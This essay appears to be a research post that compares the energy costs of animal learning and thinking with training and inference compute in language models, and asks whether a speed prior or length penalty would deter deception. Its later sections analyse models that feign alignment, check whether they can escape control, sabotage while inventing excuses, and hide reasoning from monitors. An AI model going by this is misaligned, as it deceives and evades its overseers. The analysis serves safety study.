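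A starving fly can't eat more, and its brain switches to the kind of memory that uses less energy. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, Plaçais and Preat (2013) starved flies for 21 hours before the spaced training. Two mutations that impair long-term memory in fed flies made no difference in starved ones, and neither did a drug that blocks protein synthesis. A drug that impairs only the lower-energy memory did make starved flies forget. When the researchers fed the flies sugar just before training, long-term memory returned.

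Plaçais and Preat then forced starving flies to form energy-intensive long-term memories. Two pairs of dopamine-releasing nerve cells normally enable these memories, and starvation had reduced the cells' activity. The researchers bred flies in which a minute of warm air switched on these cells and one neighbouring pair. When warmed after each round of training, starved flies formed long-term memories but survived about 30% less time. Warming alone didn't shorten their lives. Nor did warming combined with smells and shocks that came separately, which gave the flies nothing to learn. The shorter survival therefore came from forming the memories rather than from the heat or the shocks.

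The brain doesn't cut back on every memory to save energy. Starving flies still form a long-term memory of a smell that leads to sugar, and they need only one round of training. Plaçais and Preat suggest that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses.

The memory that flies form after intensive training without rests also uses energy, even though the 2005 experiment detected no effect on survival. Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila*, found that this memory depends on burning fat in the flies' nerve cells.

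Animals also seem to remember less than their brains could. In *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species*, Vishwanath, Comyn and colleagues (2026) reduced the level of a protein that removes calcium from mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. This made the mitochondria more active. Flies and mice with this change in their memory circuits remembered smells after training that left normal animals with no lasting memory. Animals may normally have this limit because it saves energy, but they may also do better if they forget things that happened only once or twice.

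### Learning as an investment

Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, worked out when an expensive memory is worth its price. In their model, a fly's daily risk of dying from lack of energy is

*h* = e^(−3.9*M*),

where *M* is its energy reserve, from 0 to 1. A fly with a full reserve has a 2% risk of dying each day, which gives it a life of about 50 days. In one version of the model, each change to long-term memory uses a tenth of a full reserve.

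Suppose a single such memory would remove a danger that otherwise kills 5% of flies each day, and the fly finds no extra food.

| Energy reserve | Daily energy risk before and after learning | Average life without learning | Average life with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2% → 3% | 13 days | 32 days |
| Half | 14% → 21% | 4.4 days | 3.8 days |

A fly should spend energy on forming the memory when it is well fed but not when it is hungry, even though the memory and the danger are the same. In the full simulations, flies lived longer if they switched between high-energy and low-energy forms of memory according to their energy reserve and how much the outcome surprised them. However, the model's reliability depends on its risk curve, and Jiang and colleagues assumed the curve's shape because they knew of no experiment that had measured it.

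The benefit of a memory also depends on how long the animal has left to use it, so an old fly gains less than a young one from a memory that takes a lot of resources to form. Similarly, developers sometimes train a small model on extra data because they expect it to be used heavily.

### Whether selection acts on the price

A starving fly's switch to a form of memory that uses less energy suggests that past selection acted on the cost of learning. Breeding experiments can test for such selection more directly, but they have to allow for two kinds of cost. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, define an operating cost as one that an animal bears when it has to use its ability to learn, compared with a genetically identical animal that doesn't. An animal may also bear a constitutive cost for having the ability, for instance by maintaining extra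 nerve cells, even if it never learns anything.

Mery and Kawecki bred flies for better learning. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one containing bitter quinine, then offered both without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the food that hadn't contained it. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the resulting populations competed less well for scarce food. The larvae hadn't been through the training, so this was a constitutive cost.

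*The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, reviews similar results. Flies bred for better learning had shorter lives. Male worms bred to be better at learning smells survived less well but had more offspring. Guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer young but survived better among predators. Pheasants in the study that had been slow to reverse a learned association lived longer in the wild, but the study didn't measure how much energy fast and slow learners used.

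The trade-off also appears in the other direction. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well than normal when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) comes closest to showing selection on the energy that learning uses, because it found that flies that had evolved on poor food learned less well. But genes that helped the flies live on poor food might have impaired learning as a side effect, in which case selection wouldn't have acted on the energy used for learning.

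Some animals seem to learn well at very little cost. *What are the costs of learning* reports that parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as other wasps, had as much body fat and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that their learning ability slowly declined towards its original level once the researchers stopped selecting for it. But these wasps lived in comfortable conditions, and using more energy may do little harm until food runs short.

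How much learning burdens an animal depends on its species and surroundings. Natural selection can reduce this burden where it affects survival or reproduction, but no experiment gives a general figure for how efficient animal learning has become.

### What a growing brain uses

The human brain uses the most energy in childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak, this equals 43% of the energy a child needs each day and 66% of the body's resting metabolism, compared with about a fifth of resting metabolism in adults. According to PsyPost, glucose use peaks at about age 5, whereas researchers had expected the burden to be greatest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

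The body grows most slowly at the ages when the brain needs the most glucose, and from infancy to puberty, growth slows as that need rises and speeds up as it falls. Kuzawa and colleagues see this as support for the idea that human children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for faster growth.

These figures give an upper limit on the energy used for learning, because a child's brain also uses glucose to grow, maintain itself and function. They also show that selection for energy-efficient learning needn't produce learning that uses little energy in total. If an energy-intensive childhood makes people much more capable as adults, selection can favour it while still favouring any change that provides the same ability for less energy.

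Experiments on mice come closer to separating the energy used for learning from the energy used to apply what has been learned. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) put a fluorescent glucose sensor into nerve cells and tracked its signal as mice learned a maze. Within a few trials, the time mice took to reach a water reward fell from over a minute to under 20 seconds, and cells in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, used much less glucose per trial. Some of that drop must reflect the shorter search. But when the researchers blocked the familiar route on the sixteenth trial, glucose use rose again without a significant change in the region's overall activity. The extra glucose may have fuelled changes in the connections between cells.

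A reaching task gave a better comparison, since each successful reach involves much the same movement. Over seven sessions, the mice's success rate rose from 20% to 50%, while the motor cortex used less and less glucose for each successful reach. When a drug blocked protein synthesis after training, glucose use stayed high. In these mice, using energy to learn the task reduced the energy needed to perform it later. Training a dense model brings no such saving, since it doesn't change the number of operations the model uses per token.

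### Paying for every change to a synapse

The energy a brain uses to learn may also depend on the size of each synaptic change, whereas a larger weight update takes a computer no extra compute. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, assumed that changing a synapse takes energy in proportion to the size of the change, in either direction. If a synapse's strength goes up by 1, down by 1 and up by 1 again, the brain uses energy for three units of change, although the net change is one unit.

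Ordinary learning rules cause a great deal of this back-and-forth movement, because learning one example partly undoes what the network learned from another. Li and van Rossum first studied a single artificial neuron with *N* synapses that has to sort *P* random patterns into two classes. If its synapses wander roughly at random until every answer is right, the energy used, as a multiple of the minimum, is

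√(π*P*) / (2 − *P*/*N*).

The minimum is the energy needed to move each synapse directly to its final value. With 1,000 synapses, the formula gives an energy use of 56 times the minimum for 1,000 patterns and about 770 times for 1,900. Synapses end up slightly closer to their starting values than the formula assumes, which lowers the minimum, and Li and van Rossum put the multiple for 1,900 patterns at about 900.

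They also trained a network with one hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits by gradient descent. Training used at least 20 times the minimum energy, and smaller steps didn't help. Their remedy, *synaptic caching*, records changes in a temporary form that takes little energy and makes them permanent only once they build up past a threshold. Opposite changes can then cancel before the brain spends the energy to make them permanent. If temporary changes take no energy and don't fade, the total energy falls to the minimum. The two kinds of memory in flies might serve this purpose, though the energy needed to change a synapse is assumed rather than measured.

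*Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* calls this somewhat similar to batching in machine learning, where a program adds up the gradients from many examples before it changes the weights. But batching doesn't avoid the bulk of the computation, because the computer still has to perform about 6*N* operations for every token in the batch, however much each weight then changes. Caching likewise doesn't reduce the number of examples the digit network has to process. A brain could therefore be under strong pressure to avoid unnecessary changes to its synapses, while a developer who copied its solution might save no training compute.

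### Fitness that counts the learning period

Energy is only part of what makes slow learning costly, since an animal that takes longer to learn also has less time to use what it has learned. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built this into a simple simulation in 1987, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated organism has 20 switches, and only one combination of settings is any use. Its genes fix some of the switches and leave the rest open. The organism tries random settings for the open switches, up to 1,000 times, and its fitness is

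1 + 19*n*/1000,

where *n* is the number of trials left when it finds the right combination. An organism that succeeds on trial 100 scores 18.1, while one that succeeds on trial 900 scores only 2.9. Both end up with the same skill.

Learning makes the problem much easier for evolution. If genes fixed every switch at random, only about one organism in a million would have the right combination. The others would all score 1, so selection would have no differences among them to act on. An organism with eight switches left to learning and the other twelve set correctly needs about 256 trials on average, and success on trial 256 scores 15.1. A descendant with five switches left to learning needs about 32 trials, and success on trial 32 scores 19.4. Selection therefore favours genes that leave less to learn, even though no organism passes on the settings it found. The pressure weakens as learning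 gets faster. Going from two open switches to one saves about two trials, which adds 0.04 points to a score of nearly 20, and chance could easily outweigh that difference.

In Grimmer's model of childhood mortality, slow learning costs lives instead of time. If each failure to identify a predator carries a chance ε of death, the logarithm of a young bird's chance of surviving childhood is

(number of failures) × log(1 − ε).

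If ε, the chance that a failure kills the bird, is 1%, a bird that fails 10 times has a 90% chance of surviving, and one that fails 40 times has a 67% chance. The timing of the failures doesn't change these chances.

In the version where the birds can breed throughout their lives, a failure after a fraction *n*/*N* of life is weighted by 1 − *n*/*N*, the share of breeding opportunities still ahead. A mistake a tenth of the way through life therefore counts nine times as much as one nine-tenths of the way through. But a safe infancy would make the earliest failures harmless. Grimmer leaves out the calories used in learning but expects that including them would also favour reaching a high level of skill sooner.

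### Training has no childhood mortality

Developers normally judge a pretraining run by the model it produces, so bad predictions early in the run don't count against it. Grimmer draws a related contrast between two ways of training a network to learn. One scores the network only on its performance at the end of learning, while the other adds up its scores throughout learning, as natural selection does in the mortality model.

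Pretraining sums the loss only within a document, so a model that recognizes a pattern sooner has a lower total loss, much as a quick learner in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has more trials left. Hinton and Nowlan's theory therefore fits learning from context better than training the weights.

Nothing in a single run, then, makes the weights favour cheaper training. That pressure has to come from someone who compares runs.

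### Developers as the source of the pressure

Developers compare network designs, data mixtures and optimizers, and keep those that let a model learn more per operation. This is the closest match in AI to natural selection for learning that uses fewer resources.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 6 × 10²⁴ training operations this year would take 10²⁴ next year and about 1.7 × 10²³ the year after. Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. It attributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms.

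Developers can use the savings to train a more capable model instead of spending less, and Anthropic still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Something similar may have happened with human childhood, if more efficient learning made it worthwhile to learn more.

Training compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, so halving *N* and doubling *D* leaves it unchanged. An animal can't so easily make up for a smaller brain with more experience, because each additional experience takes time and could kill it. Animals therefore faced a pressure to learn from few examples that developers don't face as long as text is plentiful. A crow's ability to learn from ten attempts is evidence of what a learning procedure can achieve, but pressure to reduce training compute needn't lead developers to the same result.

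Comparisons between runs can also favour fast early learning. Full-sized runs are too expensive to repeat for every idea, so developers test many changes on small models or short runs. Suppose one optimizer reaches a loss of 3.0 after 1% of a run and 2.2 at the end, while another reaches 3.3 and then 2.0. A developer who stops both at 1% will pick the first, although the second produces the better model. Fast early learning is also favoured in animals that may die young, but for a different reason: an ability that develops too late is of no use to them.

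### From cheap learning to learned reasoning

Developers directly select the learning procedure, which includes the network's architecture, the optimizer and the choice of data. Byrnes's table lists these as the counterpart of the genome. The developers' selection affects the finished model's reasoning only through that procedure. For example, a shorter training run may favour solutions that gradient descent finds early, and a smaller network has less room for solutions that need many weights.

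A solution that is quick to learn may be slow to use. A child can memorize the products of all pairs of numbers up to 12, which takes months but makes each answer immediate. Learning to add repeatedly takes less time, but then working out 12 × 12 takes a dozen steps. The same trade-off applies to a model that writes out its reasoning, and pressure to save training compute could push it towards the method with more steps. A developer who wants shorter reasoning has to penalize its length separately.

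This matters for the argument that a speed prior would discourage a model from pretending to share its developers' aims. An optimizer that halves the compute needed for training does not thereby penalize the ten extra steps of reasoning that the pretence requires in Carlsmith's example. It could even reduce the compute needed to learn the pretence, if training happened to produce it.

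## What the biological costs of running a brain say about inference compute

All three biological analogies treat inference compute as the counterpart of the resources a brain uses to run, so we can use evidence about those resources without deciding which analogy is right. But the relevance of that evidence to a model depends on whether anything in the model's training favours using less compute, as hunger and predators favoured animals that could think quickly on little food.

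### How much energy thinking takes

The adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of its energy use at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's power use at about 17 watts, or about 350 kilocalories a day, and estimates that a demanding task raises its glucose use by only about 5%. That increase is less than one watt, or about 1% of the whole body's resting energy use, and takes less than a fifth of a gram of sugar an hour.

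The increase is so small partly because the resting brain is already active. It maintains its cells, consolidates memories and keeps up background activity, which may help it respond quickly when a task begins. Glucose use rises in the regions that work on the task, while activity falls in some others.

A person's brain uses about 17 watts at rest and 18 while working on a puzzle, so thinking less saves an animal very little energy. Larger savings have to come from the brain's size and design, which evolution can change but the animal can't. A language model, by contrast, performs no operations while it waits for a user, and an answer twice as long takes about twice as many operations.

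Jamadar and colleagues describe several features that keep the brain's energy use down. Sending a signal over a long distance in the brain can take 35 times as much energy as computing within a local circuit, and most connections are short. The visual system represents a scene with a small share of its cells. Humans use more energy and behave more flexibly than reptiles, which have smaller brains and more stereotyped behaviour. However, much of the work on this trade-off relies on models rather than experiments.

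The same review compares the brain's 17 watts with a large computing cluster's 2 megawatts, about 120,000 times as much. This overstates the brain's efficiency advantage, because a cluster can serve many people at once. If it served 120,000, it would use about as much power per person as a brain does.

### Why people avoid mental effort

The demands of running a brain also affect behaviour within a lifetime, because people learn to avoid mental effort. In experiments reported by Wouter Kool and colleagues in 2010, players repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. Each card's colour determined which of two simple judgements they had to make about its number. In one deck the colour changed often, so players had to keep switching tasks, while in the other it usually stayed the same.

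Players tended to favour the deck with fewer switches, including those who hadn't noticed the difference. Avoiding mistakes and saving time didn't fully explain this preference, which changed with rewards. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) describes a general tendency to choose the least demanding option, which psychologists call the law of least work.

Neuroscientists have no consensus on what people save by avoiding effort (Otto et al., 2026). One candidate is energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) reports that blood glucose stays stable during mental tasks, which suggests that they use little extra energy. However, it also reports that such tasks deplete glucose in particular regions of animals' brains. Another candidate is opportunity cost. As *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (2015) explains, a brain that concentrates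 on one task gives up whatever else it could have done with the same limited capacity.

Opportunity cost seems to explain why people avoid mental effort better than energy use does, because hard thinking adds little to the energy the brain uses. Someone doing a tax return can't follow a conversation at the same time, even if they have plenty of energy. Effort avoidance would then be evidence of pressure to free the brain for other tasks rather than to save energy. Developers have both reasons to want shorter answers from a model, because each token uses electricity and occupies a chip that could be serving another user.

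### Pretraining sets a ceiling

Ordinary pretraining has no counterpart to effort avoidance. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) points out that networks run for a fixed number of layers, which ordinary gradient steps can't change.

Suppose a model has 100 layers. One set of weights reaches its prediction of the next token by layer 60, and another needs 90 layers to reach the same prediction. Both run through all 100 layers and have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the one that needs less computation. The architecture does limit computation, because a method that needs more than 100 layers wouldn't fit.

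Developers could push a model to use less compute by letting it answer from an earlier layer and penalizing it more the later it answers. The model would then use fewer operations on easy tokens than on hard ones, and a method that finished by layer 60 would score better than one that needed 90 layers.

### Putting a price on length

RL gives a model more freedom, because it can write a short or long chain of reasoning before it answers. Compute therefore varies between attempts, which meets one of the two conditions for pressure to save compute. But if the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer scores the same however long the reasoning was. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, note that RL tends to make reasoning longer.

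Developers can satisfy the other half of the test by including length in the score. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the reward

*c* × [1 − α σ((length − mean) / SD)].

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the model's correct answers to the same question, so an answer doesn't automatically lose reward because a hard question needs more reasoning. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets how strong the penalty is.

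Suppose correct answers to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.95, and one of 5,000 tokens scores 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so stopping early without a correct answer doesn't raise the score.

Arora and Zanette applied this to a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, using only 100 rounds of RL. With α at 0.1, its answers on the MATH test shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its answers to harder competition problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Answers shrank proportionally most on easy questions. Compared with the same training without a penalty, α = 0.2 cut length by 77% on school-level problems and by 22% on the competition problems. The strongest penalty they tried, 0.4, reduced accuracy more, probably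 because length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

The strength of the pressure also depends on how the optimizer compares scores. GRPO, one of the standard forms of RL, subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer ends up with

(α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.7.

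α cancels, so a tiny penalty pushes towards shorter answers as hard as a large one. When Arora and Zanette included this division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method.

### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this on a model with 1 billion weights, subtracting 0.005 per token from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. After 50 steps, average length on school maths problems had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%.

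On these problems, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. Training had worked as designed, but the penalty per token was too high for anyone who cared about correct answers.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) explains the trade-off in general terms. If accuracy depends on length *L* and each token costs λ, the reward is

accuracy(*L*) − λ*L*.

If a model is rewarded for accuracy minus a penalty of λ per token, its reward is highest where one more token raises accuracy by exactly λ. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the penalty stops the reasoning too early for the model to reach its best accuracy. An animal choosing an escape route faces a similar trade-off, and should stop thinking when the danger of further delay would outweigh the benefit of a better choice. The paper proposes rewarding longer reasoning at first and penalizing it only once accuracy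 has levelled off.

Longer reasoning isn't always more accurate, however. Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, a model with 4 billion weights got 24.7% right with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer and got 19.5% right.

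They found that when a model answered the same question many times, longer reasoning made its most common answer more likely to be correct but also made the individual answers vary more. For example, a model might go from solving one problem in 60% of attempts to solving two problems in 45% of attempts each. Its most common answer could then be right on both, although a single attempt would be less reliable on the first. A developer who can run many attempts may therefore want longer reasoning than one who can run only one.

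Penalties can also fall more heavily on padding than on useful steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each step raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and penalizes the least useful steps most. It reports that reasoning was 64.3% shorter on average and accuracy was 5.7% higher than with the original model.

Not every limit on length creates a graded pressure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that treat an already short answer differently.

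| Method | Rule | Effect on a short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Cut off the attempt at a fixed length, then score it | No pressure to shorten it |
| L1 | Penalize any distance from a length stated in the prompt | Pressure to lengthen it if it is below the target |
| Group length penalty | Reward correct answers for being shorter than other attempts at the same question | Pressure to shorten it further if other attempts are shorter |

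ThinkPrune sets an upper limit, as the number of layers does in pretraining, although attempts that would exceed the limit lose reward. The group penalty most resembles competition between animals, because an answer's score depends on how its length compares with the lengths of the other answers in its group.

Length penalties can also produce something like human effort avoidance. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026) describes a model that had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens. The original model checked each word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty on maths problems, it was right 84% of the time, though each model made 100 attempts, so part of the difference could be chance. In half of its failures, the trained model had read paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. When the prompt asked it to work step by step, it went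 back to checking every word.

### Selection for models that are cheap to serve

Developers can also reduce inference compute by giving a model fewer weights, even if the smaller model writes more. Before Arora and Zanette applied their own training, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged about 5,200 tokens per answer on MATH, compared with 4,000 for the model with 7 billion. The smaller model used 28% as much compute per answer, but it got about 84.5% of answers right, compared with 93% for the larger one.

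Developers can recover some of the lost ability by training the small model on more data or by using distillation, in which it learns from a larger model's outputs. Both models in this comparison learned to reason from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Distillation doesn't always work. Arora and Zanette tried to distil a model with 32 billion weights into models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion. The small models wrote much longer and more sophisticated-looking reasoning but did worse on maths tests than comparable models without it, so the extra compute was wasted.

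Selection for models that are cheap to serve meets the test for cost pressure. Designs differ in how much compute they need, and a company that serves an expensive model may have to raise its prices, accept losses or keep users waiting. This selection resembles natural selection on brain size more than effort avoidance, because a dense model uses all its weights on every token, even for an easy question, just as an animal has to feed its whole brain even when it thinks little.

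But the pressure is to reduce the compute needed for a useful answer, which doesn't favor any particular kind of reasoning inside the model. Once a developer has chosen a small network, nothing in gradient descent favors leaving part of it unused.

### The argument for a speed prior

A speed prior might guard against deception because a model with a hidden goal has to do some reasoning that an honest model can skip. Carlsmith divides this extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it can safely escape human control yet, which is difficult if developers set traps for it. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to invent excuses and keep them consistent.

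Against this, a deceptive model may be simpler in one respect, because it can have almost any goal and still behave well in training. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three imaginary programs:

- The honest program stores a goal close to the one that training rewards, and pursues it.
- The slow deceiver stores a very simple goal of its own. In every episode it has to work out afresh that it should behave well and what training rewards.
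- The fast deceiver stores both goals and a test for whether training is over.

The fast deceiver is longer than the honest program, and slower because it has to run the test, so it has no advantage in simplicity or speed. The slow deceiver is shorter than the honest program but slower. Whether training favours the slow deceiver or the honest program depends on how strongly it selects for short programs over fast ones. The essay argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search also has to consider wrong answers.

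In Carlsmith's example, pretending takes 0.1% of the model's computation. He estimates that storing a more complicated goal would take at most 0.0001% of its weights, and he guesses that the speed disadvantage of pretending is larger than the advantage of having a simpler goal. This comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much to training as the same percentage of weights, which nobody has established.

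### Objections to the speed prior

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that a very strong speed prior would favour memorized tables. Looking up an answer can be faster than calculating it, but a table is useless for questions it doesn't contain. He imagines a program that predicts how balls move in a box. If balls in the training data collide only with their neighbours, the fastest program checks only neighbours. It fails once the balls mix, while a simple rule that checks every pair would keep working.

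Varied training data would reduce this problem, since the balls would sometimes mix in training too. A commenter also pointed out that looking something up takes time. Finding one entry among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no steps, while checking whether a binary number is odd takes one, because the last digit is enough. A table therefore helps only when the rule is slow to apply.

Memory weakens the argument for a speed prior in another way, because a deceptive model that had stored the conclusion "do well in training" could look it up and lose little time. Carlsmith notes that storing the conclusion could also undermine the deception, because training might keep the conclusion, which produces good behaviour, and remove the hidden goal that led to it.

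Hubinger raises another problem for models that search for their own methods. The quickest search may stop at the method that is easiest to find, which is likely to be simple but not necessarily the quickest to run. A speed prior on the whole model could then produce a preference for simplicity inside it, which the prior's supporters had hoped to counteract.

In his essay, he also argues that evolution in effect gave people a strong speed prior, because brains have a great deal of memory but carry out successive steps slowly. Human abilities show that a system with such a prior can still solve complex problems. He doubts that the prior accounts for human values, which may depend on many inborn details.

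People can also lie, even though their brains evolved under pressure to use little time and energy. Carlsmith observes that deception often succeeds among humans, so the mental effort it takes can't be prohibitive. The energy measurements support this. If an hour of hard thinking takes less than a fifth of a gram of sugar, the energy used to think up a lie could hardly have mattered to selection. The time and attention it takes might have mattered more.

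### Could a length penalty remove the pretence?

Arora and Zanette's formula can be used to estimate how easily the length penalty for pretending could be too small to notice amid the noise of training. If pretending adds 10 tokens to answers that average 10,000, with a standard deviation of 2,500, and α is 0.2, the average reward for a correct answer falls by less than 0.0002. Raising the chance of a correct answer by about 0.02 percentage points would make up for that.

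Random variation in length would also hide the difference. If half of the answers contained the extra tokens, the difference in average reward would only become as large as its statistical error after roughly 250,000 correct answers. Arora and Zanette's training generated about 25,600 answers in total. If every answer contained the pretence, there would be no difference for training to act on.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) reaches a similar view about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by RL. It forecasts a 75% chance that a short deceptive passage at the start of the model's reasoning would survive a comparable amount of RL, even with a mild length penalty. The essay attributes the absence of such passages in ordinary training mainly to pretraining on human text, in which people trying hard to solve a maths problem are seldom plotting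 something else.

A length penalty also counts only the tokens a model writes. A short inference might fit within the layers that produce a single token, where extra computation is not penalized up to the ceiling. The penalty could then hide the pretence instead of removing it. The same essay predicts that the more dangerous kinds of planning will need more steps than current models can fit between tokens. If so, that planning would have to appear in the written reasoning.

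Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning still reveals what influenced a model's answer. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a remark that most of a doctor's colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. A second model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had affected the answer. It could usually still detect the cue's influence after the first model had been trained with length penalties, though less reliably when the reasoning had become far shorter.

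The other measure was whether the reasoning on one case helped an observer predict the model's answer to a similar one. This got worse in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent, which no explanation could offset. In one setting, reasoning became 65% shorter and this measure improved.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that stronger penalties made models more likely to acknowledge relying on a hint, even when the reasoning was the same length. These results make it less likely that brevity by itself hides a model's reasons. They are weaker evidence about deception, because neither experiment gave the models a secret to protect.

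### Which stages the brain can inform

Evidence about brains is least useful for predicting what pretraining does to the weights, since the loss doesn't penalize computation. It is more useful for understanding how developers choose a model's size, because a larger brain and a larger model both use more resources whatever the task, and the benefits of the extra size have to justify that use. Even for that choice, the 17 watts a brain uses don't indicate how small a model can be, because neurons and chips use energy so differently.

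RL with a graded length penalty is the closest match to effort avoidance. Human behaviour gives some reason to expect models to take shortcuts on tedious tasks, as in the spelling test. Developers can't use it to work out how long a model's reasoning should be, because they set the penalty per token and can change it overnight. An animal's penalty for thinking longer depends on its surroundings, so a minute of thought may be harmless in a burrow but fatal in the open.

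The timing of the pressure also differs. The need to save energy affected brains throughout their evolution and helped determine how they are wired, whereas developers usually add length penalties after pretraining has already given a model most of its abilities. A hundred rounds of RL were enough to shorten reasoning substantially, and a model that had begun to skim could still check every word when asked. In these cases the penalty seems to have changed which existing methods the model used.
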